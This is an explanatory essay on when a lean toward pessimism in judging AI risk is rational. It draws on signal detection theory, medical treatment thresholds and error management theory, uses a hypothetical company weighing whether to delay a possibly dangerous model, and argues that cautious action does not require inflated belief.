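# When a Pessimistic Bias in Judging AI Risk Is Rational

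## False alarms, misses and the threshold for acting

People who study artificial intelligence disagree widely about how dangerous it is. The harms they discuss range from fraud and cyberattacks to weapons built with a model's help and, at the extreme, AI systems that people can no longer control. The worst of these harms have no past cases to estimate their frequency from, so some judgments about them will be wrong. People can fear something harmless or dismiss something deadly.

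Many people argue that judgments of AI risk should lean toward pessimism because overlooking a real catastrophe would do far more harm than guarding against an imaginary one. Statisticians, doctors and evolutionary biologists have studied this kind of argument for decades, and they have worked out when making one type of mistake more often than the other is the best anyone can do. Their results support part of the argument, but they concern what to do at a given level of doubt. Applying them to what people should believe or tell others takes a further step.

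Suppose a company has trained a new AI model, and its testers find ambiguous signs that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company can release the model on schedule or hold it back for three months while engineers build safeguards. There are four possible outcomes, because the model may or may not be able to give that help, and the company may release it or delay.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
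|---|---|---|
| **Hold the model back** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Release the model** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A false alarm, or false positive, means treating a danger as real when it is not. A miss, or false negative, means treating a real danger as absent. The company does not know whether the danger is real. It has only a credence, the probability it assigns to the danger given its evidence. To decide whether to act, it needs a threshold probability, the credence above which this precaution is worth taking.

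Whether AI is "dangerous enough to act on" depends on the action, because each precaution has its own threshold. A week of extra testing and a permanent ban on the model may address the same danger, but the ban sacrifices far more, so a credence that easily justifies the testing may fall far short of justifying the ban.

### Deriving the threshold

Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, each measured against the right choice in the same circumstances. If the model is harmless, the right choice is to release it, and F is how much worse off everyone is because the company held it back. If the model is dangerous, the right choice is to hold it back. That choice has downsides too, so M is only the extra loss from releasing the model instead.

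Now let p be the company's credence that the danger is real. Holding back is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Releasing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Holding back is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F,

and a little rearranging turns this into

p > F/(F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the company should act on whichever possibility it finds more likely. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10 percent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 percent.

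In a version of the example with made-up figures, a needless delay costs $10 million, and releasing a dangerous model does $190 million more harm than holding it back would. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 190), or 5 percent. A company that sees an 8 percent chance that the model is dangerous should hold it back, even though it thinks the model is very probably harmless. Its caution comes entirely from the costs, not from a pessimistic estimate. Whether a more pessimistic belief would add anything useful is a separate question.

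Since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), doctors have used the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. B corresponds to M and H to F, so this equals F/(F + M).

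Medical thresholds for treatment can be low. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes patients who may have a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, but are allergic to the contrast agent that the definitive test requires. Many physicians say they would start such a patient on blood thinners at a 5 to 10 percent chance of a clot. By the threshold formula, those physicians are treating a missed clot as 9 to 19 times worse than needless treatment. The same calculation works for anyone who calls for a precaution and will state a credence, and it turns a vague disagreement about caution into a specific one about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

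Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula fails when the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. For instance, a doctor diagnoses a recurrent clot by finding the clot, which is the event that blood thinners are meant to prevent. If the chance of that event is included in both the probability and the estimate of harm, it counts twice. An AI company can easily make the same mistake. "The model could help an amateur" and "an amateur will use the model to cause an outbreak" are different dangers with different probabilities. For the first, M has to be an average over everything that might follow, including the likely case in which nobody tries. For the second, the probability already covers whether anyone tries and succeeds, so M should be the full harm of an outbreak.

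### The lion and the smoke detector

The best-known use of this reasoning outside medicine and engineering concerns the body's defences. Randolph Nesse, who works on evolution and medicine, had long wondered why pain, cough, fever and anxiety so often seem excessive, given that doctors can usually block them with drugs without causing harm. On his website, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that he could not at first believe his calculation that false alarms should vastly outnumber responses to real danger when a defence places little burden on the body. He traces the first clear statement of the idea to *Why We Get Sick*, his 1994 book with George Williams, and he developed it in papers published in 2001 and 2005. Under what he calls the smoke detector principle, a good defence system gives many false alarms when responding is a small burden and missing a danger could do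 serious harm, just as people accept a smoke alarm that burnt toast sets off because they want one that never misses a fire.

Nesse's standard example is a noise that might be a lion. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), running away uses 100 calories, and someone who stays put and is attacked loses 10,000. Nesse writes that if running gives complete protection, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a lion exceeds the calories used in running divided by the calories lost in an attack, which is 100/10,000, or 1 percent.

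This formula is equivalent to F/(F + M), and it has no sum in the denominator only because Nesse counts a miss differently. He enters the full 10,000 calories, but a person who rightly ran would still have burned 100, so a miss loses 9,900 more calories than the right choice. F is therefore 100, M is 9,900, and F/(F + M) is again 100/10,000. In general, if a response uses C calories and the damage is D, then F = C and M = D − C, so F + M = D.

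The two ways of counting are easy to confuse. Nesse (2005) confuses them in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, in a case where the defence costs 1, the harm is 10, and danger and noise are equally common. He adds the cost of the defence to the harm when he should subtract it, and gets a cost ratio of 1/11, while his own table of costs gives 1/9. These ratios correspond to thresholds of about 8 percent and 10 percent, so the error makes little difference there. It would make more difference for an expensive precaution, where C is a large fraction of D.

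Nesse's 2018 paper also states that 99 percent of responses in the lion example will be false alarms, and that these are normal, but the figure is true only of noises exactly at the 1 percent threshold. A person with that threshold also runs from every noise that is more likely to come from a lion. Suppose that three kinds of noise are equally common, and that the chance of a lion is 1 percent for the first, 10 percent for the second and 60 percent for the third. The right policy is to run from all three. Out of 300 noises, 71 come from lions, so about 76 percent of the responses are false alarms.

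Nesse states the point more carefully in the 2005 paper. In his example, fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an unprotected attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000, so 999 flights in 1,000 will be false alarms "at this response threshold". When he models a range of cues with the same thousandfold difference, about 50 percent of responses are false alarms if half of the cues come from real danger, and 89 percent are if a tenth of them do. A system that is working properly therefore still produces many false alarms, but their share depends on how common the danger is and how good the evidence is, as well as on how much worse an attack is than fleeing. Somebody who has raised ninety-nine false alarms about AI cannot cite the lion example to claim that this is the expected number.

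Assuming that running gives complete protection is also generous. Nesse's short answer to the Edge website's 2004 annual question, *What's Your Law?*, states the rule without this assumption. A defence is worthwhile when the loss from using it is less than the expected reduction in harm. If running from the lion averts only half of the damage, it saves 5,000 calories instead of 10,000, and the threshold doubles to 2 percent. If it averts a tenth, the threshold is 10 percent. If it averts a hundredth, running uses as many calories as it saves, so it is never better than staying put, even with the lion in plain view. Djulbegovic and colleagues get the same result for drugs, where the threshold rises in proportion as the treatment becomes less effective.

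A huge harm lowers the threshold for a precaution only if the precaution would reduce that harm. This matters for AI because arguments for caution tend to focus on the size of the harm. If the company spent three months building safeguards that any determined user could get around in an afternoon, the size of the possible outbreak would do very little to justify the delay.

### From credence to evidence

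The company's credence, so far taken as given, depends in practice on how common the danger was to begin with and on what the tests found. Signal detection theory treats these two factors separately. Engineers developed the theory to detect electronic signals in noise, and Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived its formula for the best threshold in 1954. David Green and John Swets then brought it into psychology with a 1966 textbook that nearly everyone in this literature cites.

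Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the theory with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their example, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 units and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the danger is real, divided by its probability if it is not. A reading of 30 units is about twice as likely in an eye with glaucoma as in a healthy one, so its ratio is about 2. At 20 units the ratio is about 1/2.

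The threshold for acting translates directly into these terms. A credence of F/(F + M) is the same thing as odds of F to M. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. So a person should act when

likelihood ratio > (probability of no danger / probability of danger) × (F/M),

where both probabilities are the ones that held before the evidence came in. Swets and colleagues write out the costs more fully, adding the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the matching error, and those sums are just F and M. The rule is the same as before. It has the advantage of showing that a rare danger and a cheap one push the same way: both raise the amount of evidence that a person should demand.

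Psychologists adopted this idea from engineers and applied it to evolution. In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) start by noting that anyone who reduces one kind of error will commit more of the other. They cite Green and Swets for the principle that a designer should bias a device toward its less harmful mistake, as the makers of fire alarms do. They then propose error management theory, which holds that natural selection has likewise favoured human judgments that err toward the less harmful mistake. Haselton and Buss credit the initial insight to Todd DeKay, with whom they put forward an earlier version of the theory in 1998.

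They studied courtship. They argued that for ancestral women, trusting a man who then left was a worse mistake than doubting one who would have stayed, and they predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. Among 217 undergraduates, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated other men's at 3.96. The gap fits the prediction but does not establish which sex was closer to the truth, and they admit that nobody can measure intentions the way a thermometer measures heat.

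The mathematics behind the theory is better established than any one of its applications. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, list many works that use the same logic, from Pascal's wager on the existence of God to models of foraging animals and Philip Tetlock's account of how states judge their enemies. They take this convergence as a sign that the phenomenon is robust. It does show that the reasoning holds across very different problems, but each application still needs its own estimate of the costs of false alarms and misses, and in several of the listed works that estimate rests on a plausible story.

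### Sticks and snakes

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) give a numerical example of the formula in which an animal sees a long thin shape in the grass. One such shape in ten is a snake and the rest are sticks. The animal loses 1 unit if it jumps away from a stick, and anything from 1 to 50 units if it fails to jump away from a snake.

With a miss cost of 1, the animal should jump only if a snake is nine times as likely as a stick to produce the evidence, because snakes are rare and, in this version, hardly worse than a wasted jump. With a miss cost of 10, Haselton and Nettle put the required ratio at 0.82 (9/11), which comes from counting a detected snake as a gain of 1 unit on top of the 10 units of harm avoided. Counting costs alone gives 0.9 (9/10). With a miss cost of 50, the ratio falls to about 0.18 by either method.

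The confusion over the last figure, 0.18, starts in the paper itself. Haselton and Nettle write that the animal should jump even when a stick is over five times more likely than a snake, given the evidence. That would be a credence of about one in six that it is a snake. But 0.18 is a likelihood ratio, which means that a stick produces this particular look over five times as often as a snake does. Sticks were also nine times as common to start with. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 0.18 gives odds of 1 to 50, or a credence just under 2 percent. F/(F + M) gives the same answer, since 1/(1 + 50) is 1/51. The animal should therefore jump at a much lower credence than their sentence suggests.

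The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A tester might report that a worrying result is "five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one", and a manager might take this to mean that the chance of danger is one in six. But the chance of danger also depends on how probable it was before the test, and it is one in six only if that earlier probability was 50 percent.

Haselton and Nettle use "bias" to mean a behavioural bias, a tendency to make one kind of error more often than the other. They call a rule unbiased if it requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and biased toward snakes if it requires less. On that definition, the animal with the 0.9 threshold has a slight bias toward snakes, even though it jumps at shapes it should consider 91 percent likely to be sticks. An animal with perfectly accurate credences would show this bias, and Haselton and Nettle say explicitly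 that by adopting a belief they mean behaving or reasoning as if it were true.

### What better evidence buys

With a threshold likelihood ratio of 0.18, an animal with poor eyesight jumps at nearly anything. How often it jumps needlessly depends on its sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the evidence separates danger from its absence, whatever the threshold. The usual model has two bell curves of equal width, one for the evidence from sticks and one for the evidence from snakes, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and looking doesn't help the animal tell snakes from sticks. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an experimenter can calculate d′ from behaviour by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracting the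 second from the first.

The results below are for 1,000 shapes, 100 of them snakes, when the loss from a miss is 50 and the animal always uses the best threshold.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Needless jumps | Snakes missed | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% | 799 | 1.3 | 866 |
| 2 | 97% | 44% | 399 | 3.2 | 557 |
| 3 | 98% | 18% | 159 | 1.9 | 255 |

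The hit rate hardly changes with sensitivity. Because misses are so harmful, the animal flees from nearly every snake at any level of sensitivity, and at d′ = 1 it can do that only by fleeing from almost everything. An animal that jumped every time without looking would lose 900 units, so the weak evidence reduces its losses very little. At d′ = 3 it flees from about as many snakes, with a fifth as many needless jumps.

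In his 2005 paper, Nesse gives better discrimination surprisingly little credit. In his example where a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, raising d′ from 2 to 4 cuts false alarms from 89 percent of all responses to 65 percent, which he describes as only a small improvement. He adds that the false-alarm rate for harmless cues stays the same, which can't be true if the 65 percent figure is right. His curves imply that the share of harmless cues that make the animal flee falls from 91 percent to about 21 percent. His 2018 paper summarizes the effect better, saying that more information reduces false alarms without compromising safety.

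Changing the threshold alters the rates of misses and false alarms without improving the ability to tell the two cases apart. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. A radiologist who calls for follow-up at a 5 percent chance of cancer might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a 2 percent threshold, the same radiologist might catch 95 and falsely alarm 50. Both pairs of numbers correspond to a d′ of about 1.6 or 1.7, so she has become no better at telling cancer from its absence. Whether 15 more detections per 100 cancers justify 30 more false alarms per 100 healthy women depends on F, M and how many of the women have cancer.

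People who get better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones can use the improvement to catch more of the dangerous cases or to raise fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, their hit rate rose from 67 to 80 percent. They could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20 percent to 8. In a referral hospital where 32 percent of 1,000 patients have cancer, the first option would find 42 more cancers, and the second would prevent 82 false alarms.

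Nobody can say where the available AI tests fall on this scale for the gravest dangers, because estimating d′ requires cases whose true status is known, and there are no confirmed catastrophes to include. Nesse had the same problem with animals and could find no data on how much danger and noise overlap. The model can still clarify disputes about false alarms. A critic who complains that AI companies hold back too many harmless models may want a higher threshold or better tests, and better tests would help people on both sides.

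### When the decision comes round again

The discussion so far has treated the choice as one made only once. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show that the standard results can reverse when the choice recurs. They model an animal that loses one unit of energy at every step, gains two whenever it feeds, and must build up a reserve of ten units to reproduce. It dies if its reserves run out or if it feeds while a predator is there. In this model, more predators make the animal less ready to flee, which is the opposite of the textbook prediction. An animal that flees has to make up the lost energy later, when predators will be just as common, so in a very dangerous place it will starve if it flees at every possible sign of a predator.

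The threshold inequality still holds, but F and M now depend on how dangerous the future is, so they cannot stay fixed while p varies. Trimmer and colleagues also find that the textbook prediction holds if fleeing does not use up the animal's reserves, and that an animal should flee readily if the danger is high now but likely to pass. A company deciding whether to delay a model for three months also needs to know whether the danger will fall. The danger will be lower at the next decision if the company spends the time on safeguards that work, but if nothing changes, the company will have delayed the model and still face the same risk.

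## Cautious action does not require pessimistic belief

The company that held its model back at an 8 percent credence was cautious without exaggerating the danger. Someone who argues that judgments of AI risk should lean toward pessimism may also want people to believe that the danger is more probable than the evidence suggests, on the grounds that underestimating it would be much worse than overestimating it. Psychologists have likewise argued over whether natural selection made people act cautiously or made them believe false things.

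McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish behavioural biases from cognitive biases. A behavioural bias is only a lopsided pattern of errors. A person has a cognitive bias if her credences depart systematically from those that Bayes' rule would give her on the same evidence. An observer can detect a behavioural bias by counting errors, but detecting a cognitive bias requires knowing what the person believes.

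One of their examples is a winnower, a farm machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If losing wheat is worse than leaving chaff in, the operator should turn the blower down. The machine's behaviour is then biased, even though it has no beliefs. Another example is the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has more than a 1 percent chance of being interested. If he knows that 2 percent of women are interested, he will approach every woman there, and 98 percent of them will turn him down. He will look very overconfident, even though his estimate of 2 percent is correct.

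McKay and Efferson object that error management theory blurs the distinction between belief and action. Haselton and Nettle count behaving as if something were true as believing it, and by that definition Clooney believes that every woman he meets is interested in him. Many of the "cognitive biases" they defend could then be cautious or bold behaviour by people with accurate credences. In that case the theory reduces to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which a person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. To add something new, error management theorists have to claim that selection favoured distorted credences because of the behaviour those credences produced.

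The complaint is fair, since an animal can jump away from sticks without any false belief about snakes. McKay and Efferson also show that an observer can infer little from the jumping. In their model, a person becomes more cautious if she thinks the danger is more likely, if she becomes surer that one error is worse than the other, or if she thinks the difference between them is larger. A rise in one of these can outweigh a fall in another. Someone who sees an AI company delay a model therefore can't tell whether its managers think an outbreak is likely or only think it would be terrible.

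### How little belief is enough

McKay and Efferson also calculate how strongly a person must believe in a danger before she will usually act on it. Let z be the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm, or M/F in the earlier notation. For someone who always picks the better option, the minimum belief is the threshold F/(F + M), which equals 1/(1 + z). For someone who chooses less reliably, the minimum rises to k/(1 + z), where k is above 1 and grows as choices become more erratic. In the case they plot, where a person must choose the cautious option 90 percent of the time, k is about 1.73.

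| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm (z) | Minimum belief, always choosing the better option | Minimum belief, McKay and Efferson's erratic chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 8% |

The minimum falls steeply at first and then flattens as the cost ratio rises. Going from equal costs to a ratio of 2 lowers the reliable chooser's threshold by 17 percentage points, while going from 10 to 20 lowers it by only about 4. McKay and Efferson conclude that a modest difference in costs is usually enough to produce a large behavioural bias, so a lopsided pattern of errors is weak evidence of extreme stakes or extreme beliefs.

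Their conclusion is about percentage points, though, which can mislead anyone dealing with small probabilities. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold by less than one percentage point, from about 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. But for someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 0.5 percent, a precaution that was not worth taking at the lower ratio becomes worth taking at the higher one.

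### The argument for accurate credences

If a weak belief is enough for action, it is hard to see what a stronger one would add. The argument that it adds nothing has four premises:

1. What a person gains or loses depends on what she does and what the world is like, and her beliefs have no effect except through what she does.
2. The best action is the one with the highest expected value, calculated with the credence that her evidence supports.
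3. She is able to hold that credence.
4. Whatever her credence is, she can take any of the available actions.

Suppose a distorted credence would lead her to some action. By the third and fourth premises, she could take the same action with an accurate credence. If it is the best action, she doesn't need the distortion, and if it isn't, the distortion makes her worse off. So a distorted credence can do as well as an accurate one, but never better.

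People satisfy the fourth premise every day. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, point out that we look before crossing a road even when we are almost certain that no car is coming. If we had to bet our lives on whether one was coming, we might well bet that it wasn't. Either mistake in that bet would be fatal, so we would choose the outcome we thought more likely. Looking before we cross shows only that we think a car is possible. McKay and Dennett call this behaviour a cautious action policy, and they doubt that many of the supposed biases in error management theory involve false beliefs.

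In *Mice Managing Mistakes*, the evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban (2012) compares two ways a mouse could be bold or cautious about jumping a trench to reach some cheese. She can estimate her chance of clearing the trench, weigh it against the size of the cheese and the depth of the drop, and jump if the expected value is positive. Or she can inflate her estimate when the cheese is large, deflate it when the drop is deep, and jump whenever the adjusted estimate is above one half. With the right adjustments, she makes the same jumps either way. But the second method requires her to work out the right answer first and then replace a true belief with a false one to reach it.

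Approaching sounds are a harder test because people do seem to misperceive the danger. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments in which the psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables. Listeners heard sounds of rising intensity as approaching faster than matched sounds of falling intensity, and judged them closer when the distance was the same. Neuhoff's explanation is that it is better to be ready for an approaching object too early than too late.

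McKay and Efferson agree that a listener should get ready early, but they deny that she gains anything by misjudging when the object will arrive. Suppose her best estimate is three seconds, ducking takes one second, and she wants a second to spare. She should start to duck one second from now. If she believes the object will arrive in two seconds and leaves the same margin, she will duck at once, a second earlier than she wanted. If she would rather catch the object than dodge it, she will close her hands too soon. She has good reason to leave a margin, because getting ready too late is worse than getting ready too early, but she can do so without changing her estimate.

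### Counting the costs twice

Kurzban's first mouse would make a mistake if she worked out the expected value of a jump and then felt a little extra confidence because the cheese was big. The expected value already includes the size of the cheese, so the extra confidence would make her attempt some jumps that aren't worth it.

The same mistake in the other direction produces too much caution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and fully averts a loss of $20 million. By the threshold formula, it is worth taking if the credence that the loss would otherwise occur is above 5 percent. A manager's evidence supports a credence of 2 percent, but she reasons that she ought to be pessimistic with so much at stake, so she raises her credence to 10 percent and pays for the precaution. She has spent $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $400,000. Over a hundred similar cases, she would spend $100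 million and could expect to avert two losses, worth $40 million in total.

The threshold is already 5 percent instead of 50 because of the size of the loss. If she also lets the size of the loss raise her credence, she counts it twice. If she multiplies every small credence by five and keeps the 5 percent threshold, she will act whenever the evidence supports a probability above 1 percent. That would be the right policy if the loss were $100 million. If she thinks the loss could be that large, she should use the larger figure in the calculation and leave the probability unchanged.

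### One belief for many decisions

A careful person can avoid double counting in a single decision by choosing the right amount of pessimism. But people use the same belief for many decisions, and the right amount is different for each.

Suppose a company's evidence supports a 2 percent chance that its model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 49. If the company multiplies the odds by ten to be safe, they become 10 to 49, or about 17 percent. A week of extra tests is justified above 1 percent, a three-month delay above 5 percent, and cancelling the model above 15 percent. At the accurate credence of 2 percent, the company should only run the tests. At 17 percent, it will also delay the model and then cancel it.

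The company could instead copy Kurzban's second mouse, dropping the separate thresholds and acting whenever its inflated credence is above 50 percent. But multiplying the odds by ten is the right adjustment only when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the company would be too careless in some decisions and too cautious in others. For the week of tests, a miss is 99 times as bad, so the odds would have to be multiplied by 99. Multiplying by ten gives a credence of only 17 percent, and the company skips tests that it ought to run. Where the two errors are equally bad, the odds need no adjustment, and multiplying them by ten would raise a true credence of 20 percent to 71 percent and trigger a precaution that isn't worth taking.

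Kurzban gives a case in which undue pessimism is dangerous. His second mouse sees a small piece of cheese, underestimates her chance of clearing the trench, and rightly stays where she is. Then a cat appears. Jumping the trench may now be her best way to escape, but she believes she would probably fall in.

The distortion also persists after new evidence. Suppose the company runs a test and gets a reassuring result that is ten times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. An accurate credence of 2 percent should fall to about 0.2 percent. The inflated credence falls from 17 percent to only 2 percent, which is what the company should have believed before the test.

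### When a distorted belief can help

Defenders of adaptive false belief reject one or another premise of the argument for accurate credences. McKay and Efferson themselves think that error management theory can still hold if some constraint makes accurate credences unattainable. For instance, the brain circuits for Bayesian reasoning might use too much energy. If a listener can't avoid misjudging when sounds will arrive, it is better to expect them too early than too late.

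Johnson and colleagues accept that an animal could manage its errors through cautious action alone if it could accurately estimate the probabilities and how bad each error would be. They then list six reasons why evolution might have produced distorted beliefs instead. Animals often lack the information they would need, and processing it would be demanding and prone to error. A cognitive bias might take fewer resources to build or run, or allow faster reactions. It might also have been easier to evolve from existing mental mechanisms. Finally, natural selection works by small improvements, so a population can get stuck with a fairly good solution when every route to a better one passes through something worse.

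Any of these constraints could be real, but listing them doesn't show that any of them operated in a given case. McKay and Efferson don't settle on one. They consider the idea that accuracy in one area comes at the expense of accuracy in another, and note that it fits badly with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists and held by Haselton and Nettle, that the mind is a set of specialised mechanisms. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, agree that cognitive biases can be optimal, but say that theorists may need to analyse how the constraints themselves evolved. Without that analysis, a theorist can explain almost any bias by supposing a suitable constraint.

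A constraint on accuracy is not enough by itself, either. In McKay and Efferson's case, the listener's estimates differ from accurate ones only by being early or late on average. A listener whose estimates run half a second late could start ducking half a second sooner and be just as safe. Believing that sounds will arrive early helps her only if she, or the process that shaped her, can't adjust when she responds instead. The exception therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that a person can choose her actions separately from her beliefs.

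Some people can't always do this. In a reply to McKay and Dennett, Haselton and Buss (2009), in *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs*, suggest that a man who wrongly believes a woman is interested may find the motivation to approach her and worry less about rejection. If he judged his chances accurately, he might know that he should approach her and still not do it. *Evolved Bayesians will be biased*, a forum post by a user called taw, argues more generally that if evolution tuned a person's estimates and decisions together, errors in one may cancel errors in the other, so correcting only the estimates could make the decisions worse.

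Suppose an official ignores every danger she thinks is less likely than not. The evidence supports a probability of 8 percent, and the right threshold for acting is 5 percent, but she believes the probability is 60 percent. She acts, which is the right decision. If a colleague persuades her that the probability is 8 percent but she keeps her rule, she will stop acting and be worse off, even though her belief is now accurate. But her mistaken belief was only compensating for a bad rule, and she would do better to replace the rule. Commenters on taw's post object that people can change how they decide through study, planning and practice. An organisation can do this more easily than a person because it can write down its thresholds before the evidence arrives.

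Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people also evolved an ability to bias themselves, based on what they learn from experience and culture about the costs of error. Having this ability would not show that they should use it when deliberating. Anyone who knows enough about those costs to choose a helpful bias could choose a threshold for action instead.

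A belief can also change the outcome directly, contrary to the first premise. Haselton and Buss suggest that a man's mistaken confidence might attract a woman who was not interested before. Of the candidates for useful false belief that McKay and Dennett survey, they accept only positive illusions, which are inflated views of one's own qualities, control and prospects that may improve health and perseverance. These beliefs are optimistic, so they offer little support for adopting a pessimistic one. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that even unrealistic optimism fits error management theory poorly, and that some of the evidence goes against it. Pessimism about AI could affect outcomes by making researchers search harder for flaws, but searching harder is an action, and researchers with an accurate credence can choose it if it is worth the effort.

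Dominic Johnson, who led the 2013 paper, had made a bolder claim in *God would be a costly accident* (2009). He argues there that belief in watchful gods discourages selfishness by making people overestimate their chance of being caught, and that the whole point of error management theory is that it is better to overestimate this chance than to get it right. He considers this a stronger defence than the one based on constraints, which he also mentions, but it is weaker, because a person who knows that getting caught would ruin him can behave well with a low and accurate estimate of the risk. Belief in the gods is useful only if he cannot act on that estimate, or if the belief benefits him in some other way.

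Most of the constraints that Johnson and colleagues list have little force for a committee with three months to decide about an AI model. The committee doesn't inherit its decision procedure from its ancestors, and it can do the arithmetic on paper. It does lack information, but that is a reason to be less certain rather than more pessimistic. Time pressure matters more. Engineers with seconds to decide whether to shut down a system can't calculate anything, but they can follow a rule such as "shut it down if this alarm sounds" without believing that the alarm is usually right.

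### What people do when only the costs change

Haselton and Buss say that their theory doesn't specify whether a bias enters at perception, belief or action, and that researchers have to find out case by case. This is difficult because most of the behaviour would look the same wherever the bias entered. McKay and Efferson discuss experiments by Wilke and Barrett in which people guessed whether each item in a random sequence would be a hit or a miss, with equal pay for correct guesses of either kind. People tended to guess that streaks would continue. Equal pay should have made their guesses reveal their beliefs, but in a random sequence every strategy earns the same on average, so they lost nothing by guessing streaks. McKay and Efferson propose tossing two coins in turn, one weighted toward heads and the other toward tails. Hits and misses would then tend to alternate, and anyone who still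 bet on streaks would lose money.

McKay and Efferson find better evidence of a cognitive bias in a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, in which hidden observers watched men and women talk in pairs. Male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than female observers did. Both groups had watched the same conversations, so it seems at least one group was biased. But McKay and Efferson allow that men and women might arrive with different expectations, each justified by past experience.

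In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tried to vary the costs and the suspected cognitive bias separately. They recruited 670 people for 20 laboratory sessions in Zurich. In each round, one participant rolled a die out of sight to set the state to red (probability 1/3) or blue (probability 2/3). The others guessed the state in turn, each after seeing a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time. In some sessions they could also see the earlier guesses.

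With equal costs, people gained 3 Swiss francs for a right guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. With unequal costs, both amounts doubled to 6 francs when the state was red. Wrongly guessing blue then left a person 12 francs worse off than guessing correctly, twice the 6-franc difference for wrongly guessing red.

A perfect reasoner who saw only her own signal would be 43 percent confident in red after a red signal and 25 percent confident after a blue one. With equal costs, the threshold for guessing red is 50 percent, so she would always guess blue. With unequal costs, it is 33 percent, so she would follow her signal and guess red about 47 percent of the time. The participants' red guesses rose from 16.9 percent to 58.8 percent, an increase of about 42 points, which is close to the predicted 47. This increase required no change in what anyone believed about the die or the signals.

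The fit is not perfect, since people guessed red more often than the perfect reasoner in both conditions. Random mistakes could explain the 16.9 percent, and a dislike of the larger loss or the influence of earlier guesses could have helped raise the other figure. The analysis didn't directly measure participants' beliefs, so it can't rule out that the higher stakes made some of them think red was more likely. The result shows that a modest difference in potential losses can strongly affect choices, and that most of this effect can be explained without a distorted belief.

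The other manipulation concerned hyperactive agency detection, a supposed tendency to see hidden agents behind events because our ancestors lost more by overlooking an enemy than by imagining one. In some sessions, the instructions used the phrase "your income falls" for a wrong guess in either state. In others, with the same money at stake, they used "we will punish you" if the state was red, with matching language about rewards. If this wording had triggered the bias, people should have guessed red more often, but Efferson and colleagues found no detectable effect.

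This is weak evidence against the bias. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that a few words on a screen in an economics laboratory may not resemble a lurking enemy closely enough to trigger it. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. In sessions with equal costs and no view of other guesses, their analysis with controls is compatible with anything from a 12-point fall in red guesses to an 8-point rise. And failing to trigger one proposed bias about hidden agents is little evidence of whether people overestimate other dangers.

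Efferson and colleagues' mathematical model gives another reason why a real cognitive bias might be hard to see. In the model, people unknowingly misread some signals as pointing to danger. If they think their signals are 90 percent reliable, but only 80 percent are right when there is no danger, their credence in the danger still tends to fall whenever it is above 1/8. They never become confident that they are safe, but they don't become convinced that they are in danger either. If they think their signals are 60 percent reliable, but only 40 percent are right when there is no danger, their credence tends to rise from any starting point. Efferson and colleagues infer that researchers have the best chance of finding a cognitive bias among people whose beliefs are already close to the truth, because even a weak bias pushes those beliefs away from the truth.

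## When a reported estimate should lean toward danger

In companies and governments, the person who estimates a danger usually doesn't decide what to do about it. A tester writes a report and a manager acts on it. The tester can hold an accurate credence and still report a different number, so the argument for accurate credences does not settle what she should report.

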